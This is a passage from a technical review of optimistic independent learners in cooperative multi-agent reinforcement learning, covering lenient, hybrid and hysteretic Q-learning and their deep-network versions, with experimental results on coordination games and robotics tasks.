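| **A plays low** | 8 or −8 | 12 or 0 | 10 or 0 |

The average rewards are the same as in the original game, except that A playing low while B plays middle now averages 6 instead of 0. Both playing high is still the best choice, with an average of 11.

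In the survey by Matignon and colleagues, recursive FMQ succeeded in 58% of trials of this game. Their earlier study had reported 35% for recursive FMQ and 21% for the original FMQ. In the later test, the agents explored about half as often and updated F more slowly, which may explain the improvement.

The formula suggests why the game is so hard. In the partly random game, two agents that play high together receive 11 every time, so F stays near 1 and the Q-value has almost no weight. If B explores middle and A receives −30, A's evaluation of high (E) falls only from 11 to about 10.96, with a learning rate of 0.1 and α_f = 0.01. In the fully random game, playing high together brings the maximum of 12 only half the time, so F is about 0.5 and E is about 11.5. If B explores middle and A receives −65, A's Q-value for high drops from 11 to 3.4 and E drops to about 7.7. If A still rates middle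 at around 10.5 from an earlier period, it abandons the best action because of one unlucky round.

### Bad luck or a teammate's mistake?

No formula can fully remove this difficulty, because an agent's own record may fit two explanations. Suppose B has played middle 100 times and received 14 in half of the rounds and 0 in the other half, in no particular order. Perhaps A always played middle too and the payoff is random, in which case middle is worth 7 and B should look for something better. Or perhaps two agents that play middle always receive 14, but A played low half the time. Then middle will be worth 14 as soon as A settles on it. B's actions and rewards are the same in both cases, so B cannot tell from them which is true.

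Time may help, because zeros caused by A's behaviour should become rarer as A settles down, whereas zeros caused by chance continue at the same rate. But A has to judge its own actions from equally ambiguous evidence, and it may settle on the wrong action or keep changing.

Matignon and colleagues describe a method from 2004 that removes the ambiguity by giving the agents a shared way to refer to joint actions. Each agent keeps a list of values, and all agents pick the same position on their lists at each step. Each position then stands for one joint action, so an agent can average the rewards for that joint action without knowing what the others did. The method has a proof of convergence. However, the lists grow with the number of joint actions, so the method loses the main advantage of independent learning, which is storing fewer values.

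### Forgiving early, judging later

Lenient learning makes agents optimistic at first and then gradually less so. In *Lenience towards Teammates Helps in Cooperative Multiagent Learning*, a revised report on work from 2005, Panait, Sullivan and Luke (2013) reason that low rewards carry little information early on, when teammates are still trying actions that they will later drop. Once the teammates have mostly settled on their actions, every reward is informative.

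Each action has its own temperature T, which starts at 500 and shrinks by 0.5% every time the agent plays that action. The agent updates its value by

Q(a) ← Q(a) + 0.05 [ r − Q(a) ]

whenever the reward r is at least as high as Q(a). If r is lower, the agent makes the update only with probability

0.01 + 2.5^(−2T)

and otherwise ignores the reward. With these settings, an agent ignores about 99% of disappointing rewards during the first 1,000 times it plays an action. By about the 1,430th time it accepts half of them, and by the 1,700th about 84%.

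Panait and colleagues traced a typical run in a fully random climbing game. Both agents first came to value middle at about 14, as a purely optimistic learner would. They therefore played it often, its temperature fell, and they began to learn from low rewards. As the value of middle fell towards 7, the agents tried other actions again. They had played high much less often, so its temperature was still high and they ignored most of its penalties. Both agents came to prefer high, the penalties became rarer, and the value of high settled near its true average.

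Lenient learners reached the best joint action in 99.9% of runs of the partly random game and 93.5% of runs of the fully random one. The second figure is not directly comparable with the 58% for recursive FMQ. In Panait and colleagues' version of the game, A receives 5 or −5 when it plays low and B plays middle, for an average of 0 rather than 6, which makes the safe action less attractive. Their trials also lasted 7,500 rounds instead of 5,000. When they ran the original FMQ on their version, it succeeded in only about 40% of runs despite extensive tuning.

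Lenience has many settings, and Matignon and colleagues left it out of their experiments because they considered it too difficult to tune. Wei and Luke later revised it as LMRL2, which keeps most settings fixed, so that only the one that controls how quickly lenience fades usually needs tuning.

Yehoshua and Amato (2020), in *Hybrid Independent Learning in Cooperative Markov Games*, replaced the gradual change with an abrupt one. Their agents record both the highest and the average reward for each action from the start. In the climbing games, they learn from the highest reward during the first tenth of the trial and from the average after that. The update is

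Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ R + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

where R is the highest reward in the early phase and the average reward in the later one. In the partly random game, the agents first value high at 11 and middle at 14. After the change, the value of middle falls towards 7 and they move to high. The agents had to explore on only 1% of their moves, because more exploration upset their policies once they began to use averages.

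Wei and Luke in 2016 and Yehoshua and Amato in 2020 each ran several methods 10,000 times on the noisy games. The success rates were:

| Method | Partly random, 2016 | Partly random, 2020 | Fully random, 2016 | Fully random, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | 18% | 59% | 18% | 50% |
| Distributed Q-learning | 28% | 29% | 39% | 38% |
| FMQ | 99% | not tested | 39% | not tested |
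| Lenient learning (LMRL2) | 99% | 71% | 90% | 35% |
| Hybrid Q-learning | not tested | 99.7% | not tested | 99.5% |

The two sets of tests agree closely on Distributed Q-learning but not on lenient learning. Yehoshua and Amato took their settings from Wei and Luke but used 10,000 rounds per trial instead of 15,000. Their list of settings also gives LMRL2 a minimum temperature of 50 and a maximum of 2, the reverse of the original values. This may be a misprint, or it may explain part of the difference in lenient learning's results. Hybrid Q-learning's lead over lenient learning is therefore less certain than its high success rates.

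### Games with more than one state

Recursive FMQ works only in games with a single state, because it depends on an action's best result recurring exactly. With several states, the result of an action includes the estimated value of the next state, which keeps changing as the agent learns. The best result may therefore never recur exactly, even if the teammates make no mistakes and nothing is random. Counting only immediate rewards would not solve the problem, because an action that reliably brings a high reward now may lead to a state where later rewards are poor.

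A successor, SOoN ("Swing between Optimistic or Neutral"), adds a "farsighted" frequency to deal with such traps. Wei and Luke found that it succeeded in almost every run of the partly random climbing game and in 87% of runs of the fully random one.

Lenient learning extends to several states more directly, since each action can have a separate temperature in each state. But agents often visit early states far more than later ones, so they could stop being lenient in an early state before they have learned what rewards follow it. LMRL2 therefore mixes a tenth of the next state's average temperature into the temperature of the action just taken at each step, which keeps agents lenient in early states for longer.

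The evidence for these repairs is mainly experimental. Panait and colleagues left open what could be proved about lenient learning. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* presents a different algorithm, with a formal guarantee that independent learners reach the best joint policy in team games with randomness and several states. To its authors' knowledge, this is the first such guarantee.

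## Ball balancing and pursuit: hysteretic Q-learning

Lenient and hybrid learners start out optimistic and become realistic later, so a designer has to choose when to make the change. Hysteretic Q-learning keeps the same degree of optimism throughout. The agent uses a smaller learning rate to lower its values after bad results than to raise them after good ones. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat proposed the method in *Hysteretic Q-Learning* (2007) for teams of robots that cannot see each other's actions. In November 2026, Maisonhaute and colleagues still listed it among the standard building blocks of multi-agent learning.

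### Two learning rates

The agent calculates the surprise δ as in ordinary Q-learning, then picks one of two learning rates according to its sign:

δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + αδ if δ ≥ 0

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + βδ if δ < 0

The rate for bad surprises, β, is smaller than α, and β/α is the hysteretic ratio. In the junction example, the agent has a value of 4 for turning left and α = 0.1. A surprise of +2.5 raises the value to 4.25. If the next surprise is −2.75, the value drops to 3.975 for an ordinary learner, below where it started, but only to 4.2225 for a hysteretic learner with β = 0.01.

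When β equals α, hysteretic Q-learning is ordinary Q-learning. Amato points out that it approaches Distributed Q-learning, the fully optimistic method, as β nears 0 and α nears 1. This limit reproduces Distributed Q-learning's update but not its tie-breaking rule. Hysteretic Q-learning needs no larger a table of values than ordinary Q-learning, but the designer has two learning rates to tune.

### Where a value settles

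Suppose that the partner's behaviour stays fixed and the game has one state. An action's value v then stops drifting when the upward corrections balance the downward ones:

α × E[max(r − v, 0)] = β × E[max(v − r, 0)]

The average on the left is the mean amount by which the value falls short of the reward, counted as zero in rounds when it doesn't. The average on the right is the mean amount by which the value exceeds the reward, counted the same way. Statisticians call a value with this property an expectile. When the two rates are equal, the expectile is the ordinary average of the rewards. As the ratio falls towards 0, the expectile rises towards the highest reward.

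The following figures for the climbing game are a calculation from this equation, not results from the papers. Against a partner that picks each action a third of the time, high brings A 11, −30 or 0. At a ratio of 0.1, its value settles at 6.67. The reward of 11 is 4.33 above that value, and the other two are 36.67 and 6.67 below it. The excesses add up to 43.33, ten times the shortfall, so the corrections cancel out. The same calculation for all three of A's actions gives:

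| Ratio β/α | High | Middle | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary Q-learning) | −6.33 | −5.67 | 1.67 |
| 0.5 | −1.60 | −0.80 | 2.50 |
| 0.2 | 3.57 | 3.18 | 3.57 |
| 0.1 | 6.67 | 4.76 | 4.17 |
| 0 (full optimism) | 11 | 7 | 5 |

For agent A, high has the highest learned value only when the ratio of the smaller learning rate to the larger is below 0.2. The payoff table is not symmetric, and B needs a ratio below 1/7, or about 0.14, because its low action yields 0, 6 or 5, while A's yields 0, 0 or 5. At 0.1, high has the highest learned value for both agents, even while their partners choose at random.

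Random payoffs call for a higher ratio. Suppose that, as in the partly random climbing game, two agents who both play middle receive 14 or 0 with equal probability, and that they have settled on this action. Each agent's value v for middle then settles where 14 − v = (β/α) × v, which gives v = 14/(1 + β/α). At a ratio of 0.1 this is 12.7, although middle averages only 7 and high would always bring 11. The value falls below 11 only at ratios above 3/11, or about 0.27, so no fixed ratio can meet this requirement and also stay below 0.2.

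This calculation is a reason to expect trouble, but it doesn't prove that hysteretic learners must fail. It assumes a partner that is completely random at first and completely settled later, whereas real learners also pass through the stages in between. A pair that moves to high while still exploring never has to escape from middle, so it isn't affected by the overvaluation that would come from settling there. The calculation also leaves out the fluctuations of a value around its balance point, which continue when learning rates are constant. At α = 0.1 and β = 0.01, about 15 zeros in a row would bring the value of middle from 12.7 to below 11.

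Games with several states add another source of error, because each action's value includes the value of the next state, which may already be too high. Random transitions can also cause overestimates directly. In the earlier example, where an action worth 0.9 had a small chance of leading to a very good state, a fully optimistic learner valued the action at 90. A hysteretic learner with a ratio of 0.1 settles at about 8.3, which is much closer but still about nine times the true value.

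### The first tests

Matignon and colleagues began with the climbing game and the penalty game, both without random payoffs. They ran 3,000 trials of 7,500 rounds, with α = 0.1, β = 0.01 and Boltzmann exploration whose temperature started at 5,000 and fell by 1% per round. The agents ended on a best joint action in the following shares of trials:

| Method | Climbing game | Penalty game, k = −100 |
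|---|---|---|
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| FMQ | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Distributed Q-learning, no tie-breaking rule | 95.8% | 50.6% |
| Independent Q-learning | 12.1% | 64% |

FMQ did equally well, but it has to store three values per action instead of one.

The penalty game shows why some attention to bad results can help. Suppose again that A, by chance, plays left on 30% of rounds, right on 20% and centre on the rest. The fixed-point equation gives these values for B:

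| Ratio β/α | Left | Right | Centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −17 | −28 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | −1.4 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 2 |

The ordinary learner prefers centre, and the full optimist values left and right equally. Only the hysteretic learner prefers left, and as B plays left more often, left becomes more attractive to A too. A small chance imbalance can therefore grow into agreement. If A instead played all three actions equally often, a learner with a ratio of 0.1 would value left and right at 0 and centre at 1.67. The ratio would have to be below 0.08 for left or right to have a higher value than centre. The 99.8% success rate suggests that the agents did not stay that evenly balanced for long.

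#### Ball balancing

In the ball-balancing task, two robots hold the ends of a flat table and try to keep a rolling ball at its centre. Every 0.03 seconds, each robot sets the height of its end to one of 15 levels. The tilt, and so the ball's acceleration, depends on the difference between the two heights. The same height at one end can therefore bring the ball back to the centre or make it roll away, depending on the height of the other end.

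The robots see the ball's position and speed, which Matignon and colleagues divided into 100 and 50 intervals. A central learner then needs 100 × 50 × 15², or 1,125,000 values, while each independent robot needs 75,000. The reward at each step is

0.8 e^(−x²/0.25²) + 0.2 e^(−v²/0.25²)

where x is the ball's distance from the centre and v its speed. It reaches its maximum of 1 when the ball lies still in the middle. A trial starts with the ball off-centre and moving, and ends after 20 seconds or when it falls off.

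Over 5,000 trials, with results averaged over 20 runs, hysteretic learners with α = 0.9 and β = 0.1 reached the same performance as central Q-learning. Independent Q-learning did only slightly worse, but Distributed Q-learning improved very slowly. The division into intervals may be one reason for this slow improvement. Two balls in the same interval can move into different ones after the same joint action, so the outcome appears random, and Distributed Q-learning is fully optimistic and keeps only the better result.

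Hysteretic and independent Q-learners perform similarly on this task. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated it with ten random seeds in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Hysteretic learners had an average return of 167.9 with a standard deviation of 2.0, and independent Q-learners had an average of 167.1 with a standard deviation of 4.1. The difference in averages is smaller than either standard deviation, although the hysteretic learners' results varied less.

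#### Two predators and a prey

Coordination matters more in the pursuit task. Two predators chase a prey on a 10 × 10 grid whose opposite edges connect. At each step, a predator moves in one of four directions or stands still. The prey stays put with probability 0.2 and otherwise moves at random to a free neighbouring square. To catch the prey, both predators must be next to it, and then one must move onto its square while the other stands still. Each predator receives a reward of 37.5 for a capture. If one moves onto the prey without this support, both receive −25, and if the predators collide, both receive −10.

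A predator beside the prey therefore faces a problem like the climbing game's. Suppose its partner is also next to the prey and still picks among its five moves at random, so it stands still 20% of the time. Ignoring later rewards, pouncing earns −12.5 on average, and an ordinary Q-learner learns to avoid it. The fixed-point equation gives pouncing a value of 19.6 for a hysteretic learner with a ratio of 0.1. Pouncing has a positive value for the ordinary learner only if the partner stands still more than 40% of the time, compared with about 6% for the hysteretic learner.

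With α = 0.1, β = 0.01 and random moves 10% of the time, hysteretic learners matched central Q-learning over 20 runs. Distributed Q-learning did worse, and independent Q-learning did worst. The independent learners' policies oscillated as each predator updated the same value whether or not its partner had supported the pounce. The central learner stored 242,550 values, one for each combination of 9,702 relative positions and 25 joint actions. Each hysteretic learner stored a fifth as many, 48,510, for a total of 97,020 across the pair.

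Matignon and colleagues also tested a pursuit task in which four predators had to surround a prey on a 7 × 7 grid. Each predator saw the others only as near or far in one of eight directions. They did not test central Q-learning, which would have needed about 41 million values. Independent Q-learners had not learned even a mediocre strategy after 10 million steps. Hysteretic learners levelled off at 115 captures per 1,000 steps after about 5 million steps, and caught the prey much more often than Distributed Q-learners.

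### When chance enters the game

In their 2012 survey, Matignon and colleagues tested the method on harder problems. With decaying exploration and a ratio of 0.1, it found a best joint action in all 500 trials of the ordinary climbing game and of the penalty game with k = −100. The rate fell to 82% in the partly random climbing game and to 0% in the fully random one.

The fixed-point equation suggests why the fully random game went so badly. Against a random partner, a learner with a ratio of 0.1 values high at 7.0, middle at 8.3 and low at 9.2. Changing the ratio doesn't solve this, because middle leads at 14 with full optimism, and high is worth less than low at any ratio between 0 and 1. The agents in the survey faced such a partner for much of each trial, since the temperature stayed above 10 for about 2,070 of the 3,000 rounds.

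Later tests of the same game gave very different results. Wei and Luke ranked hysteretic learning between Distributed Q-learning, which succeeded in 39% of their runs, and independent Q-learning, which succeeded in 18%. Yehoshua and Amato reported that it succeeded in 95.0% of 10,000 trials, compared with 93.9% in the partly random game and 100% in the original. They took settings from Wei and Luke, who had tuned each method separately for each game. For hysteretic learning, Wei and Luke had chosen random moves 1% of the time in the original and fully random games, and Boltzmann exploration in the partly random one.

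When agents explore on only 1% of their moves, they rarely act at random, and a pair tends to keep playing the actions it first settles on. Two agents that both play high would try middle together about once in 90,000 rounds, and Yehoshua and Amato's trials lasted 10,000. Such a pair would not discover the misleading reward of 14. This could explain a high success rate, but not why Wei and Luke found a much lower one. The 95% is therefore weak evidence that hysteretic learners can distinguish chance from a teammate's mistakes. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) also describes them as tending to drift towards inferior policies when random rewards are misleading.

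Optimism can also do harm in games without penalties. Yehoshua and Amato tested a game with two states, random transitions and rewards between 0 and 1, in which the agents do best by giving up a slightly higher immediate reward to reach a better state. Independent Q-learners found an optimal joint policy in 91.7% of trials, and hysteretic learners in only 59.9%. Wei and Luke had ranked hysteretic learning first of six methods on this game, but their agents learned for four times as many steps. The method's performance, even relative to other methods, evidently depends on how long the agents learn as well as on the game.

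#### A noisy game with several states

In the first state of Craig Boutilier's coordination game, one agent's action takes the pair either towards a safe reward of 7 or to a riskier state. In the riskier state, they receive the best reward in the game if they choose the same action and a penalty k if they don't. The first agent has to choose between these routes before it knows whether the two will coordinate.

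With k = −100 and no randomness, hysteretic learners reached the best outcome in all of the survey's 200 trials, compared with 6% for independent Q-learners. Matignon and colleagues then replaced the safe 7 with 14 or 0 at equal odds and raised β from 0.01 to 0.05, which raised the ratio from 0.1 to 0.5. With both changes, hysteretic learners succeeded in 39% of trials, independent Q-learners in 12% and Distributed Q-learners in none. Without the penalty, hysteretic learners succeeded in every trial despite the random reward. They had trouble only when they had to both discount a penalty and judge a random reward correctly.

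Maisonhaute and colleagues report that hysteretic Q-learning outperforms Distributed Q-learning. It did so in the noisy version of Boutilier's game, but without randomness both methods succeeded every time.

### Larger teams

To see what happens with more agents, Matignon and colleagues designed a penalty game for any number of players. Each player chooses among three actions, a, b and c. The team receives:

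- 10 if at least half of the players choose a and the rest choose c
- −100 if fewer than half choose a and the rest choose c
- 2 if at least half choose b and the rest choose c
- 0 otherwise

In the noisy version, the third outcome pays 12 or 6 at equal odds instead of 2. Its average of 9 is still less than 10. The survey reports these success rates over 500 trials:

| Agents | β | Hysteretic, no noise | Hysteretic, noise | Independent, noise | Recursive FMQ, noise |
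|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| 3 | 0.05 | 99% | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| 4 | 0.01 | 100% | 14% | 6% | 92% |
| 5 | 0.01 | 91% | 56% | 10% | 94% |

The value of α was 0.1 throughout, so the ratio was 0.5 for the small teams and 0.1 for the larger ones. A team that has settled on the noisy outcome values it at exactly 10 when the ratio is 0.5, but at 11.5 when the ratio is 0.1. The larger teams would therefore have preferred it to the best outcome. That can't be the whole explanation, because independent Q-learners would value the noisy outcome correctly at 9, and they did even worse. With more teammates, the others' actions also vary more, and all of that variation affects the same reward.

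Recursive FMQ, which is limited to games with one state, stayed above 90%.

The survey also tested a harder version of pursuit, in which a predator's chosen move succeeded only 80% of the time, captures earned a reward of 10, and collisions and unsupported pounces earned −50. After 10,000 practice trials, hysteretic learners caught the prey about 40 times per 1,000 steps and Distributed Q-learners about 25 times, while independent Q-learners did worst. Hysteretic learners received about 3.3 penalties per 1,000 steps, compared with 6.1 for Distributed Q-learners and 2.3 for independent ones. These are averages over only five runs, but the order of the penalty rates is what one would expect if more optimistic agents take more risks.

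With four predators, hysteretic Q-learning lost its earlier advantage over independent Q-learning. Both methods made their first captures at about the same time, after more than 5,000 trials of 1,000 steps, but the independent learners then improved faster. In Matignon and colleagues' 2007 test, each predator was rewarded for its own position near the prey, but in their survey, all four were rewarded whenever at least one was in a suitable position. The different results may therefore be due more to the rewards than to the methods.

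#### A surface with 270 actuators

The largest test used a surface of 9 × 30 actuators, small devices that together push an object towards a goal. Each actuator is a separate agent that can push in one of four directions or do nothing. It observes the object's position but not the other actuators' actions. Actuators beside the object push three times as strongly as those under it. The reward is 10 for reaching the goal and −50 for touching the east or west edge.

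Each agent needs a table of only 1,015 values, for 203 positions and five actions. A central table would need a column for each of 5^270 joint actions, a number with 189 digits. The actual coordination problem is much smaller than that, because at most 16 actuators can affect the object at once.

After 300 trials, independent Q-learners took about 20 steps to move the object to the goal, where the minimum is three if no action misfires. They still touched an edge about four times per trial, and their policies were unstable. Hysteretic learners took a similar number of steps but touched the edges more often, so their total rewards rose more slowly. Distributed Q-learners failed to coordinate.

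In the climbing game, forgiving the −30 penalty lets the agents discover a better joint action. In ball balancing, the edge penalty marks a place the agents should avoid, and they can reach the goal without risking it. Hysteretic learners underweight both kinds of penalty equally because they respond only to whether a result was better or worse than expected.

### Why the ratio depends on the teammates' exploration

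The ratio has to be lower when more teammates explore. Suppose, for example, that one action earns 10 if all teammates do their part and −100 if any of them explores, while a safe action always earns 2. Each teammate explores on 10% of its moves. With one teammate, the penalty occurs 10% of the time, and the first action keeps the higher value at any ratio below 0.71. With four teammates, at least one explores 34% of the time, and the ratio has to be below 0.15. With ten, at least one explores 65% of the time, and the ratio has to be below 0.04.

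Matignon and colleagues also conclude from their tests that an agent must be more optimistic the more the others explore, so β cannot be chosen separately from the exploration schedule. *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) cites this dependence as a reason hysteretic learners struggle with random rewards. More optimism protects an agent from its teammates' mistakes, but also makes it easier for lucky payoffs to mislead the agent.

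The best ratio changes during learning as exploration decays. Early on, teammates' exploration causes many bad results, and a low ratio limits how much these reduce the estimated values of good actions. Once teammates have almost stopped exploring, most of the remaining variation comes from the game itself, and a ratio near 1 would give more accurate estimates. A hysteretic learner with fixed learning rates cannot raise its ratio as exploration declines.

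The best setting also varies between games with the same average payoffs. With α at 0.1, Wei and Luke found that the best β was 0.0001 for the original climbing game, 0.01 for the partly random version and 0.001 for the fully random one. The values for the original and fully random games differ by a factor of ten, although hysteretic learners explored on 1% of their moves in both. Such settings would be hard to guess for a new task without running many trials.

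*A Hysteretic Q-learning Coordination Framework for Emerging Mobility Systems in Smart Cities* (Chalaki and Malikopoulos, 2020) applies hysteretic learning to automated vehicles at a crossing without traffic lights. Each vehicle chooses its acceleration using its own position and speed, those of the vehicle ahead, and the positions of three vehicles that might cross its path. A vehicle loses 100 points if it enters the shared area while a conflicting vehicle is inside, which can happen because another vehicle enters at the same moment. To make coordination easier, Chalaki and Malikopoulos also reduced exploration steadily over training and added a first-in, first-out rule for entering the crossing, so the vehicles don't have to work out the order by trial and error.

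### Optimism as a taste for risk

Two learning rates produce optimism, but they don't show what an optimistic team is trying to maximise. Zhang and colleagues approach the question through theories of risk. A risk-neutral decision-maker ranks gambles by their average payoff, while a risk-seeking one gives extra weight to the best results. One standard way to do so is to value a random reward r at

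(1/λ) ln E[e^(λr)]

where λ is a positive number that sets the appetite for risk. Near λ = 0 this is the average, and as λ grows it approaches the highest reward. For A in the climbing game with a random partner, λ = 0.1 gives 3.0 for high, 2.6 for middle and 2.0 for low. The best action leads, as it does for a hysteretic learner with a ratio of 0.1, although the two formulas weight the rewards differently.

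Zhang and colleagues show that this kind of risk-seeking is equivalent to a form of optimism about behaviour. The agent evaluates a policy as if the team could depart from it in favourable ways, but subtracts a penalty that grows with the size of the departure. A larger λ reduces the penalty for assuming better behaviour. This fits the original reason for optimism, that teammates who make mistakes now will probably improve.

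In the exact version of Zhang and colleagues' theory, the agent is optimistic only about the team's actions and still averages over random changes of state. An independent learner in a noisy game needs to make this distinction. But to make the values learnable from each agent's own experience, they assume that the same joint action in the same state always leads to the same next state. Their practical method therefore doesn't show how to separate bad luck from a teammate's mistake.

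They first tested the idea in a small grid world where two agents could try for a good joint position, with a penalty if one missed it, or stay at a safer, less rewarding one. With exact values, risk-neutral agents spent most of their time at the safe position and risk-seeking agents at the best one. In ball balancing, agents that learned from experience with λ = 0.04 averaged a return of 169.2 with a standard deviation of 1.6, compared with 167.9 and 2.0 for hysteretic learners. The improvement is small, and the ranges overlap.

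*Hysteretic Policy Optimization* (Sana, Piovesan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same asymmetry for a different purpose. It trains a single language model, so there are no teammates whose mistakes it must allow for. It gives less weight to below-average answers because failures far outnumber successes early in training. In one test, a weight of 0.6 led to a final reward of 0.83, compared with 0.71 for ignoring those answers and 0.72 for giving them full weight.

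## Hidden information and neural networks: deep hysteretic and lenient learners

The learners described so far kept a table with an entry for every state and action, and in most tasks they could see the whole state. A robot with a camera may never receive the same image twice, so a table is of little use to it, and it cannot see behind walls. From 2017 onwards, researchers rebuilt hysteretic and lenient learning with neural networks to handle such cases. Optimism still helped agents coordinate, though random rewards continued to mislead them.

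### From tables to networks

A deep Q-network replaces the table with a neural network, a formula with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called weights. The agent feeds in its observation, and the network returns one Q-value per action. Learning adjusts the weights to reduce the square of the surprise. Similar observations produce similar values, so the agent can often act sensibly in situations it has never seen. However, correcting the value of one situation also shifts the values of others. Watkins and Dayan's guarantee also no longer applies, because it requires a look-up table.

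When a single observation doesn't reveal the state, the agent needs memory. A recurrent network carries information from one step to the next, so its Q-values can depend on where a target was before it disappeared from view.

Most deep Q-learners also use experience replay. The agent stores each step (observation, action, reward and next observation) in a large memory and trains on random samples from it. It can then learn from each step many times, and the mixture of old and new steps keeps the network from fitting only its latest experience.

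### Stale experience

Replay reuses old experience as if it were still accurate, but it often isn't when teammates are learning. In the game with two equally good doors, suppose robot A's memory holds 1,000 rounds in which it tried both doors equally often. Robot B went north 80% of the time in the first 800 rounds and south 80% of the time in the last 200. Against B's current behaviour, north is worth 2 to A and south is worth 8. But the average over A's memory is 6.8 for north and 3.2 for south, so A learns to go to the wrong door. Without replay, A could have gradually adapted to B's change.

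*Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues, 2017) tested two remedies in the video game StarCraft. Each agent controlled one soldier and saw only that soldier's surroundings. Teams of three or five agents fought an equal number of soldiers controlled by the game.

One remedy, importance sampling, weights each stored step by the probability that the teammates would take the same actions now, divided by the probability of those actions when the step was stored. An old round in which B went north gets a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and one in which B went south gets 0.8/0.2 = 4. With these weights, A's old rounds give the correct values of 2 and 8. But A has to know its teammates' policies to compute the weights, and independent learners don't know them.

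The other remedy adds a "fingerprint" to each observation, consisting of the number of training rounds so far and the current exploration rate. The network can then learn that the same situation was worth less early in training, when teammates often acted at random. An independent learner can use this remedy if all agents follow the same exploration schedule.

Plain replay beat no replay in every test, despite the stale data. Fingerprints greatly improved networks without memory, while importance sampling helped them only slightly. As exploration faded, most of the importance weights became tiny, so few stored steps had much influence. Recurrent networks gained less from either remedy, and gained nothing in the battles with three soldiers a side. Foerster and colleagues found that a recurrent network's memory already contained enough information to estimate the exploration rate, probably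 because it had recorded how randomly the soldiers were moving.

### Capturing two targets at once

*Deep Decentralized Multi-task Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Omidshafiei, Pazis and colleagues, 2017) combines a recurrent deep Q-network with hysteretic learning. It also changes the replay memory to address the equilibrium selection problem. If two robots draw separate random samples, A may train mostly on meetings at the north door and B mostly on meetings at the south door, so they learn to choose different doors. In the paper's system, all agents train on the same stretches of the same episodes. They can do this without communicating if their random number generators start from the same seed.

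In the main task, two agents chase two moving targets on a grid whose opposite edges connect. Each agent has to catch a particular target but isn't told which. The team receives a reward of 1 if both agents catch their targets at the same time, and 0 otherwise. An agent always knows its own position, but at each step it has a 30% chance of not seeing the targets. Each move also has a 10% chance of not going where the agent intended. On a 6 × 6 grid, an agent's own position and those of the two targets can combine in 46,656 ways. There are about 100 trillion possible sequences of three such observations, far too many to store in a table.

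The network without hysteresis became unstable on a 5 × 5 grid and failed to learn on 6 × 6 and 7 × 7 grids. The hysteretic network did well on all three. In an easier version with one target that was always visible, the hysteretic network earned an average of 0.76 on an 8 × 8 grid, compared with 0.05 without hysteresis. With three agents and three targets on a 4 × 4 grid, only 0.02% of the joint states gave a reward, and only the hysteretic agents learned to coordinate.

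Omidshafiei and colleagues attribute the difference to teammates' exploration, since one agent's exploratory move can make both agents miss the reward. Their comparison isolates the effect of hysteresis but not that of the aligned memories.

#### Why were the best ratios so high?

In deep hysteretic networks, β usually means the hysteretic ratio itself. *Likelihood Quantile Networks for Coordinating Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu and Amato, 2020) explains that good surprises use a fixed learning rate, such as 0.001, and bad ones use that rate multiplied by β. Omidshafiei and colleagues found that ratios from 0.1 to 0.6 consistently led to good coordination on the 6 × 6 grid, and that 0.4 to 0.5 worked best. Matignon and colleagues had mostly used a ratio of 0.1 with Q-tables.

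Omidshafiei and colleagues do not explain the difference. One conjecture is that failure carries little penalty in target capture. In the climbing game, agents need a low ratio to discount a penalty of −30. A failed capture gives a reward of 0, the same as not trying, so at any ratio an attempt that sometimes succeeds looks better than doing nothing.

Overestimation may also matter more in long tasks, because each value builds on the next one. Suppose that each step of a route succeeds 90% of the time, that any failure ends the attempt with nothing, and that the route leads to a reward of 1. Ignoring discounting, the fixed-point equation for hysteretic learning gives these values:

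| Ratio | Five-step route | Ten-step route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (true value) | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

At a ratio of 0.1, the long route looks almost as good as the short one, although it succeeds far less often. A ratio of 0.4 preserves more of the difference. Omidshafiei and colleagues found that hysteretic agents overestimated their returns. Matignon and colleagues had raised the ratio to 0.5 for some noisy games, so 0.1 was not a universal setting even for tabular learners.

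### Lenient networks

*Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Gregory Palmer and colleagues, adapts lenient learning to neural networks. A lenient learner needs a temperature for every state-action pair, which is impractical when the states are images. Palmer and colleagues therefore used another network to compress each image, then converted the result into a short binary key. Images with the same key share temperatures.

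When the agent stores a step in its replay memory, it also stores the current leniency,

l = 1 − e^(−KT)

where T is the temperature and K is a constant. If the surprise is negative when the agent later replays the step, the agent ignores it with probability l. With K = 3, it ignores 95% of bad surprises at the starting temperature of 1 and 26% at a temperature of 0.1.

In long tasks, leniency can fade too early in the opening states, a problem that LMRL2 addressed by mixing in the next state's average temperature. Palmer and colleagues instead update the temperatures after the episode ends, working backwards. A step that came t steps before the end has its temperature multiplied by

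e^(ρ × d^t)

With ρ = −0.01 and d = 0.95, the temperature falls by 1% for the last step, 0.36% for a step 20 moves earlier, and only 0.006% for a step 100 moves earlier. The agents therefore start to average rewards near the goal while they are still optimistic about how to get there. A ceiling on all temperatures also falls slowly, so leniency eventually fades everywhere.

#### Carrying goods together

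They tested the method on a transport task. Two agents leave a room, stand on either side of an item and carry it to a drop zone. The item moves only if both choose the same direction, and the only reward comes on delivery. The shortest solution to the original layout takes 33 steps. After 5,000 training episodes without random rewards, the agents needed the following average numbers of steps:

| Method | Original layout | Narrow passages |
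|---|---|---|
| Hysteretic, ratio 0.5 | 36.4 | 45.3 |
| Hysteretic, ratio 0.6 | 36.1 | 704.9 |
| Hysteretic, ratio 0.8 | 528.9 | not listed |
| Lenient, earlier cooling method | 36.9 | 376.2 |
| Lenient, backward cooling | 36.8 | 45.7 |

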